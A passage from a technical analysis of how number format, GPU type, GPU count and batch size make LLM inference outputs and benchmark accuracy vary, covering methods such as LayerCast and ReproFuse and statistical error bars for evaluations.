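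The 2.2 percent may be correct, because it accompanies a histogram that Yuan and colleagues may have drawn from fewer than 12 configurations, which would lower the share. They also write that "over 90%" of examples diverged in BF16, which is compatible with the appendix's 99.60 percent but oddly cautious. For a comparison over all 12 configurations, 5.80 percent is the figure to use.

The two FP32 entries for Qwen2.5 that combine a position of −1 with a non-zero share are harder to resolve. The shares correspond to 2 problems on AIME'24 and 9 on MATH500. The zero spread in output length doesn't rule out that Qwen2.5's outputs diverged. R1-Distill-Llama also has zero spread in length on AIME'24 in FP32, although two of its outputs diverged, at token 13,520 on average. That can happen if every run of both problems continued to the token limit.

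Llama-3.1's FP32 result on AIME'24 is also strange. Five problems (16.67 percent) diverged, at a mean position of 1,976.40, in outputs of at most 2,048 tokens. For the mean to be that high, all five must have matched for at least 1,690 tokens. If near ties were spread evenly through the text, all five would be extremely unlikely to diverge so close to the end. The cause might be how the software cut off or compared the outputs, or repetitive text near the limit. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how often FP32 outputs diverge in general.

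These discrepancies do not affect the main contrast between the formats. They involve at most a few percent of the examples in a benchmark, except on AIME'24, where a single problem is 3.33 percent of the examples.

### How much output length varies

Changing the configuration also changes how long the outputs are. The table gives the average standard deviation of output length, in tokens, for R1-Distill-Qwen.

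| Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 5,508 | 4,283 | 263 |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 8,893 | 8,027 | 548 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 8,036 | 7,477 | 646 |

R1-Distill-Qwen's standard deviation of 9,190 tokens is very large, at 28 percent of the 32,768-token output limit. R1-Distill-Llama's is slightly higher on AIME'24, at 9,349 tokens. The non-reasoning models vary much less on the same benchmark in BF16, with standard deviations of 211 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 119 for Llama-3.1. This is partly because their output limit is lower, but their standard deviations are also smaller as a fraction of that limit, at 10 and 6 percent.

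FP16 delays divergence much more than it reduces the spread in output length. On the medium programming problems, R1-Distill-Qwen's mean first-divergence position rises from 44 to 268 tokens, but the spread in length falls by only 10 percent. Outputs that diverge at token 268 can still run for thousands more tokens and end at different lengths.

FP32 mostly helps by preventing divergence. Its average of 139 tokens on MATH500 includes the 94.2 percent of problems with identical outputs, which contribute zero. Among the divergent problems alone, the average is about 2,400 tokens, close to the 2,800 in BF16. On the medium programming problems, the averages for divergent problems are about 2,750 in FP32 and 8,900 in BF16, so the divergent outputs there also vary less in FP32. However, these averages cover different problems in each format, and the ones that still diverge in FP32 may be unusual.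 The table's figure of 646 tokens for the hard problems (646.30 in the paper) is identical to R1-Distill-Llama's figure for the medium ones, probably because of a copying mistake, so it needs caution.

Yuan and colleagues warn that this variation could undermine research on shortening models' reasoning, which compares output lengths before and after some change. But the 9,190 tokens describe a single problem, and researchers usually report the mean length over a benchmark, where longer and shorter outputs partly cancel out. If the lengths vary independently from problem to problem, the mean over the 30 AIME'24 problems would have a standard deviation of at least 1,700 tokens, and the mean over MATH500 at least 120. A method that shortens outputs by 1,000 tokens could therefore appear to fail, or to work twice as well as it does, on one AIME'24 run, whereas the improvement would show up fairly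 reliably on MATH500.

### GPU count, batch size and GPU type

To find out which settings matter most, Yuan and colleagues compared the spread in the top token's probability. They held one setting fixed, calculated the spread across the remaining configurations, and repeated this with that setting at another value. They did this for all four models and five benchmarks in BF16 and FP16, which gives 40 comparisons for each row below. They left out FP32 because it varies so little.

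| Comparison | What varies within each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 L40S GPUs against 2 | Batch size | Larger spread with 4 GPUs in 32 of 40 |
| 4 A100 GPUs against 2 | Batch size | Smaller spread with 4 GPUs in 32 of 40 |
| Batch size 32 against 8 | GPU type and GPU count | Smaller spread with batch size 32 in 37 of 40 |
| A100 against L40S | GPU count and batch size | Larger spread on the A100 in 38 of 40 |

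The middle column is important for interpreting the results. The comparison of 2 and 4 GPUs measures whether changing the batch size matters more on 2 GPUs or on 4, not how much the probabilities change when someone moves from 2 GPUs to 4. Similarly, the batch-size comparison measures how much the choice of GPUs matters at each batch size.

The 40 comparisons are also far from independent. They reuse the same four models on the same machines, and the software will often use the same kernels for a given model whatever the benchmark. Therefore, 32 out of 40 is much weaker evidence than it would be from 40 independent experiments.

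Yuan and colleagues conclude that more GPUs tend to increase instability. The L40S results support this, but the A100 results show an equally strong trend in the opposite direction. They call the A100 trend "less consistent" and suggest that the A100's generally higher instability may outweigh the effect of the GPU count. That could explain why the values are higher for both 2 and 4 A100s, but not why the order reverses. A more likely reason is that the GPU count determines the size of the matrix slice on each GPU, and the software chooses its kernels by GPU type and matrix size. Whether batches of 8, 16 and 32 use the same order of addition can therefore depend on the combination of GPU type and count. On their project page, Yuan and colleagues also describe the effect as having no fixed direction, saying that running on more GPUs is "simply different", not more accurate.

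The paper reports that larger batches "consistently" reduce the spread. This holds for batches of 32 compared with 8, though the reductions are mostly modest. Between 8 and 16 there is hardly any trend, with the spread falling in 23 of the 40 comparisons and rising in 17. The paper's proposed explanation is that small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors accumulate. But the spread measures disagreement between GPU setups, which can be small even when all of them have large rounding errors. Large batches might instead reduce disagreement because they give each GPU enough work without splitting sums, so different GPUs more often add in the same order. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't record which kernels ran.

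The difference between the GPU types is the most consistent result. In BF16, the spread is on average about 11 percent larger on the A100. Yuan and colleagues suggest that differences in floating-point hardware and memory explain this. The hardware explanation is doubtful because Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix units of the two GPUs behave identically. Each group also contains only one type of GPU, so the spread arises from changes in GPU count and batch size. The kernels that vLLM and its libraries select on the A100 for different batch and slice sizes are a more natural place to look for the cause.

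The paper doesn't compare the effect of batch size with that of the GPUs, but its data allow it. In BF16, the average spread is 0.35 percentage points when only the batch size varies and 0.43 points when only the GPU type and count vary. The spread from varying the GPUs is larger for all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The GPU comparison covers four configurations instead of three, but that accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the 24 percent increase. Changing the GPUs therefore seems to disturb the probabilities somewhat more than changing the batch size, but someone who always uses the same machine would still see most of the variation if the batch size changed.

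These trends are in the probabilities before any token has changed, but Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in accuracy by GPU count, batch size or GPU type.

### LayerCast

Running the whole model in FP32 is the simplest remedy, but an expensive one. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, a modification of vLLM that stores most of the model in 16 bits and computes in 32. It works as follows:

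1. The software loads the model in FP32.
2. It converts the weights and biases of the linear layers, which perform most of the matrix multiplications, to BF16 for storage.
3. When the model reaches a layer, the software converts that layer's weights back to FP32, carries out the multiplication in FP32 and moves on to the next layer.

If the developers released the model in BF16, converting its stored weights to FP32 loses nothing, since FP32 can represent every BF16 number exactly. LayerCast improves stability because it does not round the results of calculations to 16 bits at each layer.

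LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition, so an A100 and an L40S can still add the same numbers in different orders and get different logits, but the differences are usually too small to change a token. Batch-invariant kernels instead fix the order and keep the 16-bit format. Their guarantee covers only one deployment. LayerCast makes output differences rare across batch sizes, GPU counts and GPU types, but offers no guarantee.

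Yuan and colleagues report that when they tested LayerCast with R1-Distill-Qwen on MATH500, fewer than 3.4 percent of outputs diverged and accuracy was about as stable as in FP32. The 3.4 percent lies between their two figures for full FP32, 2.2 and 5.80 percent. They tested LayerCast's accuracy only on A100s, in six configurations. If they measured divergence in the same six, comparing it with the 12-configuration share of 5.80 percent would favour LayerCast, because fewer configurations give fewer chances to diverge. LayerCast appears to diverge about as rarely as full FP32, and far less often than BF16.

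LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32. The saving is less than half because only the stored weights shrink, and intermediate results stay in FP32. Cooper and colleagues also found that the published code leaves the final layer, which produces the logits, in FP32. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this uses about 1 GiB more memory than the method requires.

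How much LayerCast slows the model down is less clear. Yuan and colleagues describe the slowdown as modest on their project page and say that the amount of weight data to load stays close to that of BF16. Cooper and colleagues disagree. LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy of the weights to the GPU's main memory before each multiplication, and the GPU then reads that copy, so it reads as much weight data for the multiplication as it would in full FP32. Reading the weights usually takes most of the time when a model generates text token by token.

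## Twelve configurations: how far accuracy spreads

A changed output affects a benchmark score only if the grade changes too. Yuan and colleagues graded the outputs from the same 12 runtime configurations and computed the standard deviation of accuracy (Std@Acc) for each model, benchmark and number format. Each cell below gives Std@Acc in percentage points for BF16, FP16 and FP32, in that order.

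| Benchmark | Problems | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 30 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 182 | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
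| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 206 | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 123 | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

In FP32, the spread never exceeds 0.78 points. In BF16, both reasoning models vary more than both non-reasoning models on every benchmark. FP16 reduces or removes the spread for the non-reasoning models in all ten cases. It helps the reasoning models much less, and in three of their ten cases the spread is larger than in BF16. This fits the divergence results, since even in FP16 a reasoning model usually writes thousands more tokens after the first difference, and its answer can change during that time.

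Accuracy can also stay the same when many outputs diverge. In FP16, 58.54 percent of Llama-3.1's outputs on the hard programming problems diverged, but its accuracy was the same in all 12 configurations.

With LayerCast, the standard deviation of R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy over six A100 configurations was zero on AIME'24 and between 0.11 and 0.49 points on the other four benchmarks. With full FP32, it was also zero on AIME'24 and between 0.13 and 0.44 points on the other four.

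### The 9 percent is not a range

The best-known number in the table, 9.15 points for R1-Distill-Qwen on AIME'24, is a standard deviation. The gap between the best and worst scores was much larger. The paper's abstract calls the figure "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and the project page, *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes swings of up to 9 points between configurations. Both descriptions suggest that 9 points is the gap between the best and worst scores.

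For example, the model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 of the 30 problems in the six A100 configurations, a mean of 13.67. The squared deviations from this mean add up to 13.33. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of runs, gives 2.67, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 1.63 problems. Divided by the 30 problems, this is 5.44 percentage points, the value Yuan and colleagues report for the A100.

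For the L40S, they give only standard deviations over various subsets of the runs. However, each score must be a whole number of problems, and only one set of scores fits all the published values to within rounding:

| GPUs | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A100 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 A100 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 L40S | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 L40S | 12 | 12 | 19 |

In BF16, the worst configuration scored 30 percent and the best 63 percent, a range of 33 points. The best score strongly affects the standard deviation, which would be 6.9 points without it. The mean of the 12 scores is 43.1 percent, almost the same as the 43.3 percent that the model scored in FP32 under every configuration. On this benchmark, BF16 therefore made the score unpredictable but did not noticeably lower it on average.

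### From graded flips to the spread of accuracy

A simple model links the graded flip rate between two runs to Std@Acc. Suppose that item i is right with probability p_i when a configuration is picked at random, and that the items vary independently of one another. The grade of item i, counted as 1 or 0, then has variance p_i(1 − p_i). Accuracy is the sum of the n grades divided by n, so

Var(accuracy) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n²

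Two runs disagree on item i if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. Each case has probability p_i(1 − p_i), so the expected flip rate between two runs is

f = (2/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

Substituting this into the variance gives

Std@Acc ≈ √( f / (2n) )

The formula can also be understood without the p_i. If fn items flip between two runs and each flip is equally likely to help or hurt, most of the flips cancel, and the typical net change is about √(fn) items.

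The product p_i(1 − p_i) is largest when p_i is one half. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed 50 percent in this model, and the standard deviation cannot exceed 1/(2√n). That ceiling is 9.13 points for the 30 problems of AIME'24 and 2.24 points for the 500 of MATH500. Solving the formula for f gives the flip rates that would explain R1-Distill-Qwen's results:

| Benchmark | Ceiling on Std@Acc | Implied f, BF16 | Implied f, FP16 | Implied f, FP32 |
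|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.13 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| MATH500 | 2.24 | 11% | 13% | 0.1% |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 3.71 | 10% | 6% | 0.5% |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 3.48 | 21% | 20% | 0.8% |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 4.51 | 3% | 10% | 0.4% |

On MATH500, a standard deviation of about 1 point in accuracy means that roughly 11 percent of the problems (54) switch between correct and incorrect from one BF16 run to another. Nearly all of these changes cancel out in the total score.

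The table also separates the effect of a benchmark's size on spread from the effect of how unstable its problems are. R1-Distill-Qwen's spread is 8.8 times larger on AIME'24 than on MATH500. AIME'24 has fewer problems, which accounts for a factor of 4.1, and its higher implied flip rate accounts for the rest.

In BF16, three of the four models have a smaller spread in accuracy on the hard programming problems than on the medium ones, even though there are fewer hard problems. This doesn't fit Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that numerical precision affects reproducibility more as problems become more complex. A likely reason is that models get most very hard problems wrong however their outputs diverge. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, solved only 7 to 9 of the 123 hard problems on the A100s.

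### Why AIME'24 reaches the ceiling

Taken literally, a standard deviation of 9.15 points would mean that the model had a 50 percent chance of solving each AIME'24 problem, which is implausible because the problems differ in difficulty. Miller (2024) works through a milder case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with the p_i spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is then 1/6, which gives a flip rate of 33 percent and a standard deviation of 7.5 points on 30 problems.

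Chance could account for the difference. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from K of them has a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), or 21 percent for 12 values. If the true spread were 7.5 points, 12 runs would give a standard deviation of 9.15 points or more about one time in eight. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 9.15-point estimate is about 6.5 to 15.5 points.

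The same uncertainty applies to the whole table. When two standard deviations are each estimated from 12 runs, they have to differ by a factor of about 1.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On AIME'24, the drop from 9.15 in BF16 to 5.74 in FP16 is a factor of only 1.6, so it's weak evidence by itself that FP16 stabilises scores. On MATH500, the drop from 1.04 in BF16 to 0.12 in FP32 is a factor of about 8.7, far above that threshold. The implied flip rates are even less certain because they depend on the square of the standard deviation. The 11 percent for MATH500 could reasonably be anywhere from about 5 to 31 percent.

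Another possible explanation is that flips on different items are correlated. A configuration might, for example, make outputs slightly longer throughout, so that more of them hit the token limit before reaching an answer. If every pair of items has correlation ρ and similar variance, the variance of accuracy is multiplied by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Correlations too small to notice on individual items can therefore matter. On MATH500, a correlation of 0.002 would double the variance, and the observed spread would then imply a flip rate of about 5 percent instead of 11. Positive correlation also removes the ceiling, because changes in items that rise and fall together don't cancel out. Negative correlation would reduce the variance, so the spread would understate the flip rate.

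The scores alone give a lower bound on the flip rate, without assuming independence. Between a run with 9 right answers and a run with 19, at least 10 of the 30 grades must have changed. Averaged over all 66 pairs of configurations, at least 10.5 percent of the AIME'24 grades changed. The actual figure is certainly higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the scores.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, sampled R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 with ten random seeds and got a mean accuracy of 52.3 percent with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. By the formula, this corresponds to a flip rate of 24 percent. If greedy runs that diverge early behave like fresh random samples, their spread should also be about 6 points. The two reasoning models in the two 16-bit formats have spreads of 9.15, 5.74, 4.60 and 6.00,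 and the square root of their average variance is 6.6. So 9.15 looks like a high estimate of a true spread of 6 or 7 points, though something specific to the configuration with four L40S GPUs and a batch size of 32 could also have contributed. Repeating that run would have helped to distinguish chance from an effect of the configuration.

The ceiling also helps check other published figures. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe standard deviations across seeds of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. Independent sampling on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation of 15 points, but a 15-point difference between the best and worst of their 20 seeds would be normal. The larger figures are therefore probably ranges rather than standard deviations.

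### No clear trend by GPU or batch size

Yuan and colleagues also calculated Std@Acc with one setting held fixed, as they did for the probability of the top-ranked token. The clear trends in the probabilities mostly disappear in the accuracies. Each row below covers 40 comparisons, across four models, five benchmarks and two precisions (BF16 and FP16).

| Comparison | Spread in top-token probability | Spread in accuracy |
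|---|---|---|
| 4 L40S GPUs against 2 | Larger with 4 in 32 | Larger in 16, smaller in 19, equal in 5 |
| 4 A100 GPUs against 2 | Smaller with 4 in 32 | Larger in 14, smaller in 18, equal in 8 |
| Batch size 32 against 8 | Smaller with 32 in 37 | Larger in 12, smaller in 23, equal in 5 |
| A100 against L40S | Larger on the A100 in 38 | Larger in 17, smaller in 20, equal in 3 |

The last row corrects two misprints, explained below. Only batch size shows a hint of a trend, and it comes entirely from FP16, where the spread is smaller with a batch of 32 in 15 comparisons and larger in 2. In BF16, which has larger rounding errors, the spread is smaller with a batch of 32 in 8 comparisons and larger in 10.

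Yuan and colleagues explain the lack of a trend by noting that a numerical difference may not flip a token, and a flipped token may not change the grade. The small number of runs is an equally important reason. The standard deviations have a relative error of about 50 percent in the comparisons of GPU counts (three runs), 41 percent for batch size (four runs) and 32 percent for GPU type (six runs). The probabilities, by contrast, are averages over many token positions. Their trends are also modest, and a standard deviation from six runs could not reveal an effect as small as the A100's 11 percent larger spread.

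One run can cause most of the difference between two standard deviations. R1-Distill-Qwen's standard deviation on AIME'24 in BF16 is 3.33 points on two L40S GPUs and 13.47 on four. The model solved 9, 10 and 11 problems in the three runs on two GPUs, and 12, 12 and 19 in the three runs on four. In FP16 the standard deviation is higher on two GPUs (10.72 points) than on four (5.10), so these results don't show a consistent effect of GPU count. The values are also coarse for models with little variation. If two of three runs solve the same number of AIME'24 problems and the third solves one more, the standard deviation is 1.92 points instead of zero.

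Two entries in the comparison of GPU types are far too large. They give Llama-3.1's spread on the easy programming problems as 9.59 points on the A100, and R1-Distill-Qwen's on the hard ones as 6.65, both in BF16. The overall spreads for the same runs are 1.00 and 1.19 points. To see that these can't all be right, let S be the standard deviation over all 12 runs, s_A and s_L the standard deviations over the six A100 and six L40S runs, and D the difference between the mean accuracies on the two GPUs. The squared deviations must add up:

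11 S² = 5 s_A² + 5 s_L² + 3 D²

For Llama-3.1, the left side is 11 × 1.00² = 11, but the A100 value of 9.59 would make the first term on the right 460. Given the L40S value of 1.08, s_A can be at most about 1.0. For R1-Distill-Qwen, the left side is 15.6, but the first term would be 221. The decimal point is evidently misplaced in both A100 entries. R1-Distill-Qwen's six individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.66, and 0.96 is consistent with Llama-3.1's total.

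### Does hardware add noise to random sampling?

Researchers often evaluate reasoning models by random sampling instead of greedy decoding. They draw several answers to each problem and report the average accuracy, known as Pass@1. In slides for a talk, Yuan and colleagues state that hardware and system settings add 0.3 to 2 percent variation to these averages. They put the variation at about 2 percent "purely from hardware/sys" for 16 runs on a small benchmark.

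Their evidence comes from six configurations, which combine 2 or 4 A100s with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, computed the average Pass@1 for each configuration, and took the standard deviation of the six averages. Random sampling would make these averages differ even on identical hardware. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found for R1-Distill-Qwen, the average of R runs has a standard deviation of 6.3/√R points. The table compares this figure with the reported values for the same model on AIME'24.

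| Runs averaged | Expected from sampling alone | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Sampling alone can explain the reported spreads. A standard deviation from six values can easily be 60 percent too high or too low, and all six entries are within that margin of what sampling predicts. On average they are slightly below the prediction, so there is no extra variation to attribute to the hardware.

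The change from 16 to 64 runs is a further test. If some configurations really favoured right answers by a lasting amount, with standard deviation h between configurations, the total variance would be

h² + 6.3²/R

More sampling would shrink the second term but not the first. If h were 1 point, the expected spread at 64 runs would be about 1.3 points, more than three times the 0.37 observed in BF16. An effect that large is therefore very unlikely for these six configurations, although they include only one GPU type.

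Yuan and colleagues treat the larger spread in FP32 than in BF16 at 64 runs as an exception, and attribute it to the small benchmark and sampling dynamics. They also interpret the drop in BF16's spread from 1.72 to 0.37 as evidence that averaging can reduce numerical instability. With only six averages per entry, neither result needs a special explanation. The number format didn't noticeably affect the average score. At 64 runs, the mean over the six configurations was 54.9 percent in BF16, 54.5 percent in FP16 and 54.4 percent in FP32.

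The numerical differences do matter to someone trying to reproduce a published number exactly. With fixed random seeds, two configurations with identical arithmetic can produce identical samples. Qwen2.5 came close to this in FP32, scoring 11.46 percent on AIME'24 at 16 runs in all six configurations, and 11.25 percent at 64 runs. In BF16, its scores differed slightly between configurations. Rounding can therefore turn an exact repeat into something closer to a new sample, which error bars based on the variation between runs already cover.

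This probably also explains the results on MATH500, where Yuan and colleagues averaged four runs. All four models have a larger spread in BF16 (0.32 to 0.60 points) than in FP32 (0.03 to 0.33). If sampled runs vary about as much as greedy runs did across configurations in BF16, averages of four independent runs should have spreads of about 0.4 to 0.8 points. BF16 therefore adds no more variation than ordinary sampling, and FP32 varies less because many of its samples are the same in every configuration. The BF16 value for Qwen2.5, 0.47, can't be checked because the detailed results repeat R1-Distill-Qwen's scores where Qwen2.5's should be.

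Factors other than rounding can also change a sample. Llama-3.1's FP32 scores on AIME'24 with 16 runs were 5.00, 5.42 and 3.75 percent for batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, and they were identical on two and four GPUs. If rounding had caused the differences between batch sizes, changing the GPU count should have changed the scores too. Perhaps the batch size changed which random numbers the software used for each answer, though Qwen2.5's scores don't show this pattern.

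Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a wider range of hardware, running the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. AIME'24 scores differed by up to 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and up to 8 for OpenRS-1.5B, a smaller reasoning model. They conclude that hardware measurably affects accuracy even after averaging over seeds. If each average covered ten seeds, their usual number for AIME'24, the standard error for R1-Distill-Qwen was about 2 points. The best and worst of five such averages would typically differ by 4.6 points by chance, so a gap of 6 is not unusual. The 8-point gap for OpenRS is harder to attribute to chance, because in most cases its versions varied across seeds about as much as R1-Distill-Qwen or less.

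Both groups' advice still holds after this correction. Yuan and colleagues recommend at least 16 runs on small benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten, and both want researchers to report the spread. Repeated runs are needed mainly because of sampling, so they would still be needed on identical hardware.

### Uncertainty over configurations and over questions

Std@Acc describes how much a score would change if someone ran the same questions on another configuration. It doesn't cover the choice of questions. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions, and asks how far the score might be from the model's average on that larger set. For items graded right or wrong, the standard error of a single run with accuracy Ā is

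SE = √( Ā(1 − Ā) / n )

R1-Distill-Qwen's 43 percent accuracy on AIME'24 has a standard error of 9.0 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±18 points. Its 87 percent accuracy on MATH500 has a standard error of 1.5 points, for an interval of about ±3 points.

Miller splits the squared standard error into two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from noise in the answers to a given question. If x_i is the expected score on question i and σ_i² the variance of the answer's score around it, then

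SE² = ( Var(x) + average σ_i² ) / n

Miller has random sampling in mind, but the formula also applies to noise from the runtime configuration. Then x_i is p_i and σ_i² is p_i(1 − p_i), so the second part is the variance of accuracy derived above. The standard error over questions for a single run therefore already includes independent configuration noise, and adding Std@Acc would count that noise twice. The standard error doesn't include a shift that affects many items together, which can't be detected from one run.

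On MATH500, configuration noise accounts for almost half of R1-Distill-Qwen's squared standard error (1.04² out of 1.52²). On AIME'24, it would account for all of the squared standard error, which is another sign that 9.15 points is unusually high.

Repeated answers reduce only the noise. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Similarly, in Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Qwen on AIME'24, averaging ten seeds reduces the seed-to-seed noise from 6.3 to 2.0 points, but the total standard error over questions falls only from about 9.1 to 6.9. The averaged score is fairly repeatable but still gives only a rough idea of how well the model would do on similar problems.

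When researchers compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. The same questions tend to be difficult for both models, so this removes much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Independent noise in the two models' answers does not cancel, so it accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty that remains. If each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.04 points across configurations on MATH500, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and configuration alone could easily produce an apparent improvement of 2 points. On AIME'24, where the standard deviation is 6.3 points per run, the difference would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Some published comparisons do use single greedy runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues list the reasoning models LIMO and Oat-Zero as examples on AIME'24.

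Greedy decoding in FP32 practically eliminates this noise, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. This removes the noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging repeated answers could have reduced the noise, but only adding questions reduces the error that comes from variance between questions.

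Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In FP32, R1-Distill-Qwen's greedy score on AIME'24 was 43.3 percent in every configuration, while its average over 64 sampled runs was 54.4 percent. On MATH500, the figures were 86.8 and 90.8 percent. The model's most reproducible score is therefore well below what it achieves with the sampling its developers used to evaluate it. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise found that higher temperatures tended to improve peak accuracy but reduce stability.

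## Three GPU generations: predicting divergence from token margins

Yuan and colleagues found that a reasoning model's outputs diverge on over 90 percent of MATH500 problems in BF16, but on only a few percent in FP32. Cooper and colleagues measured the two quantities that produce this divergence, the token margin and the numerical shift, and used them to predict how many outputs would diverge. They ran three models on three NVIDIA GPUs of different designs, the A100 (Ampere), the L40S (Ada Lovelace) and the H100 (Hopper). Each run used one GPU, vLLM, greedy decoding and a batch size of 32, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

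The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, AIME'24 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Cooper and colleagues compared ordinary BF16 with LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and computes in FP32, and with ReproFuse, their own set of kernels. ReproFuse also computes in FP32 but fixes the order of addition.

### How many outputs differ between GPUs

A problem counts as divergent if any two GPUs gave different outputs with the same seed. The number in brackets is the mean first-divergence position over divergent pairs of runs. The last column gives the percentage of pairs of BF16 runs that gave different outputs on the same GPU with different seeds.

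| Model and benchmark | BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse | BF16, between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 66.64% (65) | 0 | 0 | 17.34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 79.60% (106) | 0 | 0 | 13.60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME'24 | 86.67% (153) | 0 | 0 | 17.78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA-Diamond | 30.81% (114) | 0 | 0 | 12.07% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 70.81% (99) | 0.23% (436) | 0.08% (671) | 5.96% |
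| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 83.60% (204) | 0 | 0 | 18.33% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME'24 | 100% (204) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 99.49% (131) | 0.51% (493) | 0 | 20.09% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88.86% (104) | 0.15% (187) | 0 | 19.06% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 93.00% (189) | 0.40% (534) | 0 | 25.40% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME'24 | 100% (208) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 100% (145) | 0.51% (3,551) | 0 | 12.74% |

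In BF16, between 31 and 100 percent of problems diverge, at mean positions of 65 to 208 tokens. With LayerCast, only 9 of 6,141 problems diverge across the three models, and with ReproFuse only one does. Because there are so few cases, LayerCast's individual positions are not very informative, and the position of 3,551 comes from a single problem.

A second table in the paper gives different BF16 shares for Qwen3-4B, 71.3 percent on GSM8K and 83.4 percent on MATH500. The difference is about six problems on GSM8K and one on MATH500, too small to matter here.

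### Different GPUs and repeated runs

The last column counts pairs of runs, but these counts can be roughly converted to problems. Three runs of a problem on one GPU either all match or differ in at least two of the three pairs. If 25.40 percent of pairs differ, as for R1-Distill-Llama on MATH500, then between 25 and 38 percent of problems had differing outputs on a typical GPU. Between GPUs, 93 percent of problems diverged. That figure pools three seeds and includes some run-to-run variation, but changing the GPU clearly causes more divergence than rerunning on the same one.

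Between seeds, 95 to 99 percent of the BF16 token margins were also identical to the last bit, so at most steps there was no shift that could flip a token. Cankaya likewise found that changing the GPU model tends to affect results more than changing the batch size, and that the number format and attention software matter more than either.

Cooper and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to changes in the batch. This is consistent with the two zeros on AIME'24, whose 30 problems all fit into one batch of 32, but not with Llama-3.2's 17.78 percent on the same problems.

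LayerCast and ReproFuse had no differences between seeds. This is expected for ReproFuse, which is batch-invariant for batches of up to 64. LayerCast is not batch-invariant. In a separate test of single matrix multiplications, its result for one row changed at nearly every batch size. If its margins were still identical at every position, its batches were probably the same in every run. The lack of differences between seeds is therefore weak evidence of batch invariance, and the test of single multiplications is much better evidence. It is unclear why the batches would have varied only in BF16.

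### How ReproFuse fixes the order of addition

ReproFuse replaces the kernels for the linear layers, where each output is a sum of K products of inputs and weights. The new kernels are meant to carry out the same operations in the same order on GPUs of any design.

To round the same way on every GPU, ReproFuse uses fused multiply-add instructions on the ordinary arithmetic cores instead of the matrix units. Each instruction computes a × b + c and rounds once, and the IEEE 754 floating-point standard specifies the result to the last bit. When Cooper and colleagues let the same kernels use the matrix units, the A100 and L40S agreed on all nine test multiplications, and the H100 differed from both on all nine. This matches what Khattak and Mikaitis found about these GPUs' matrix units.

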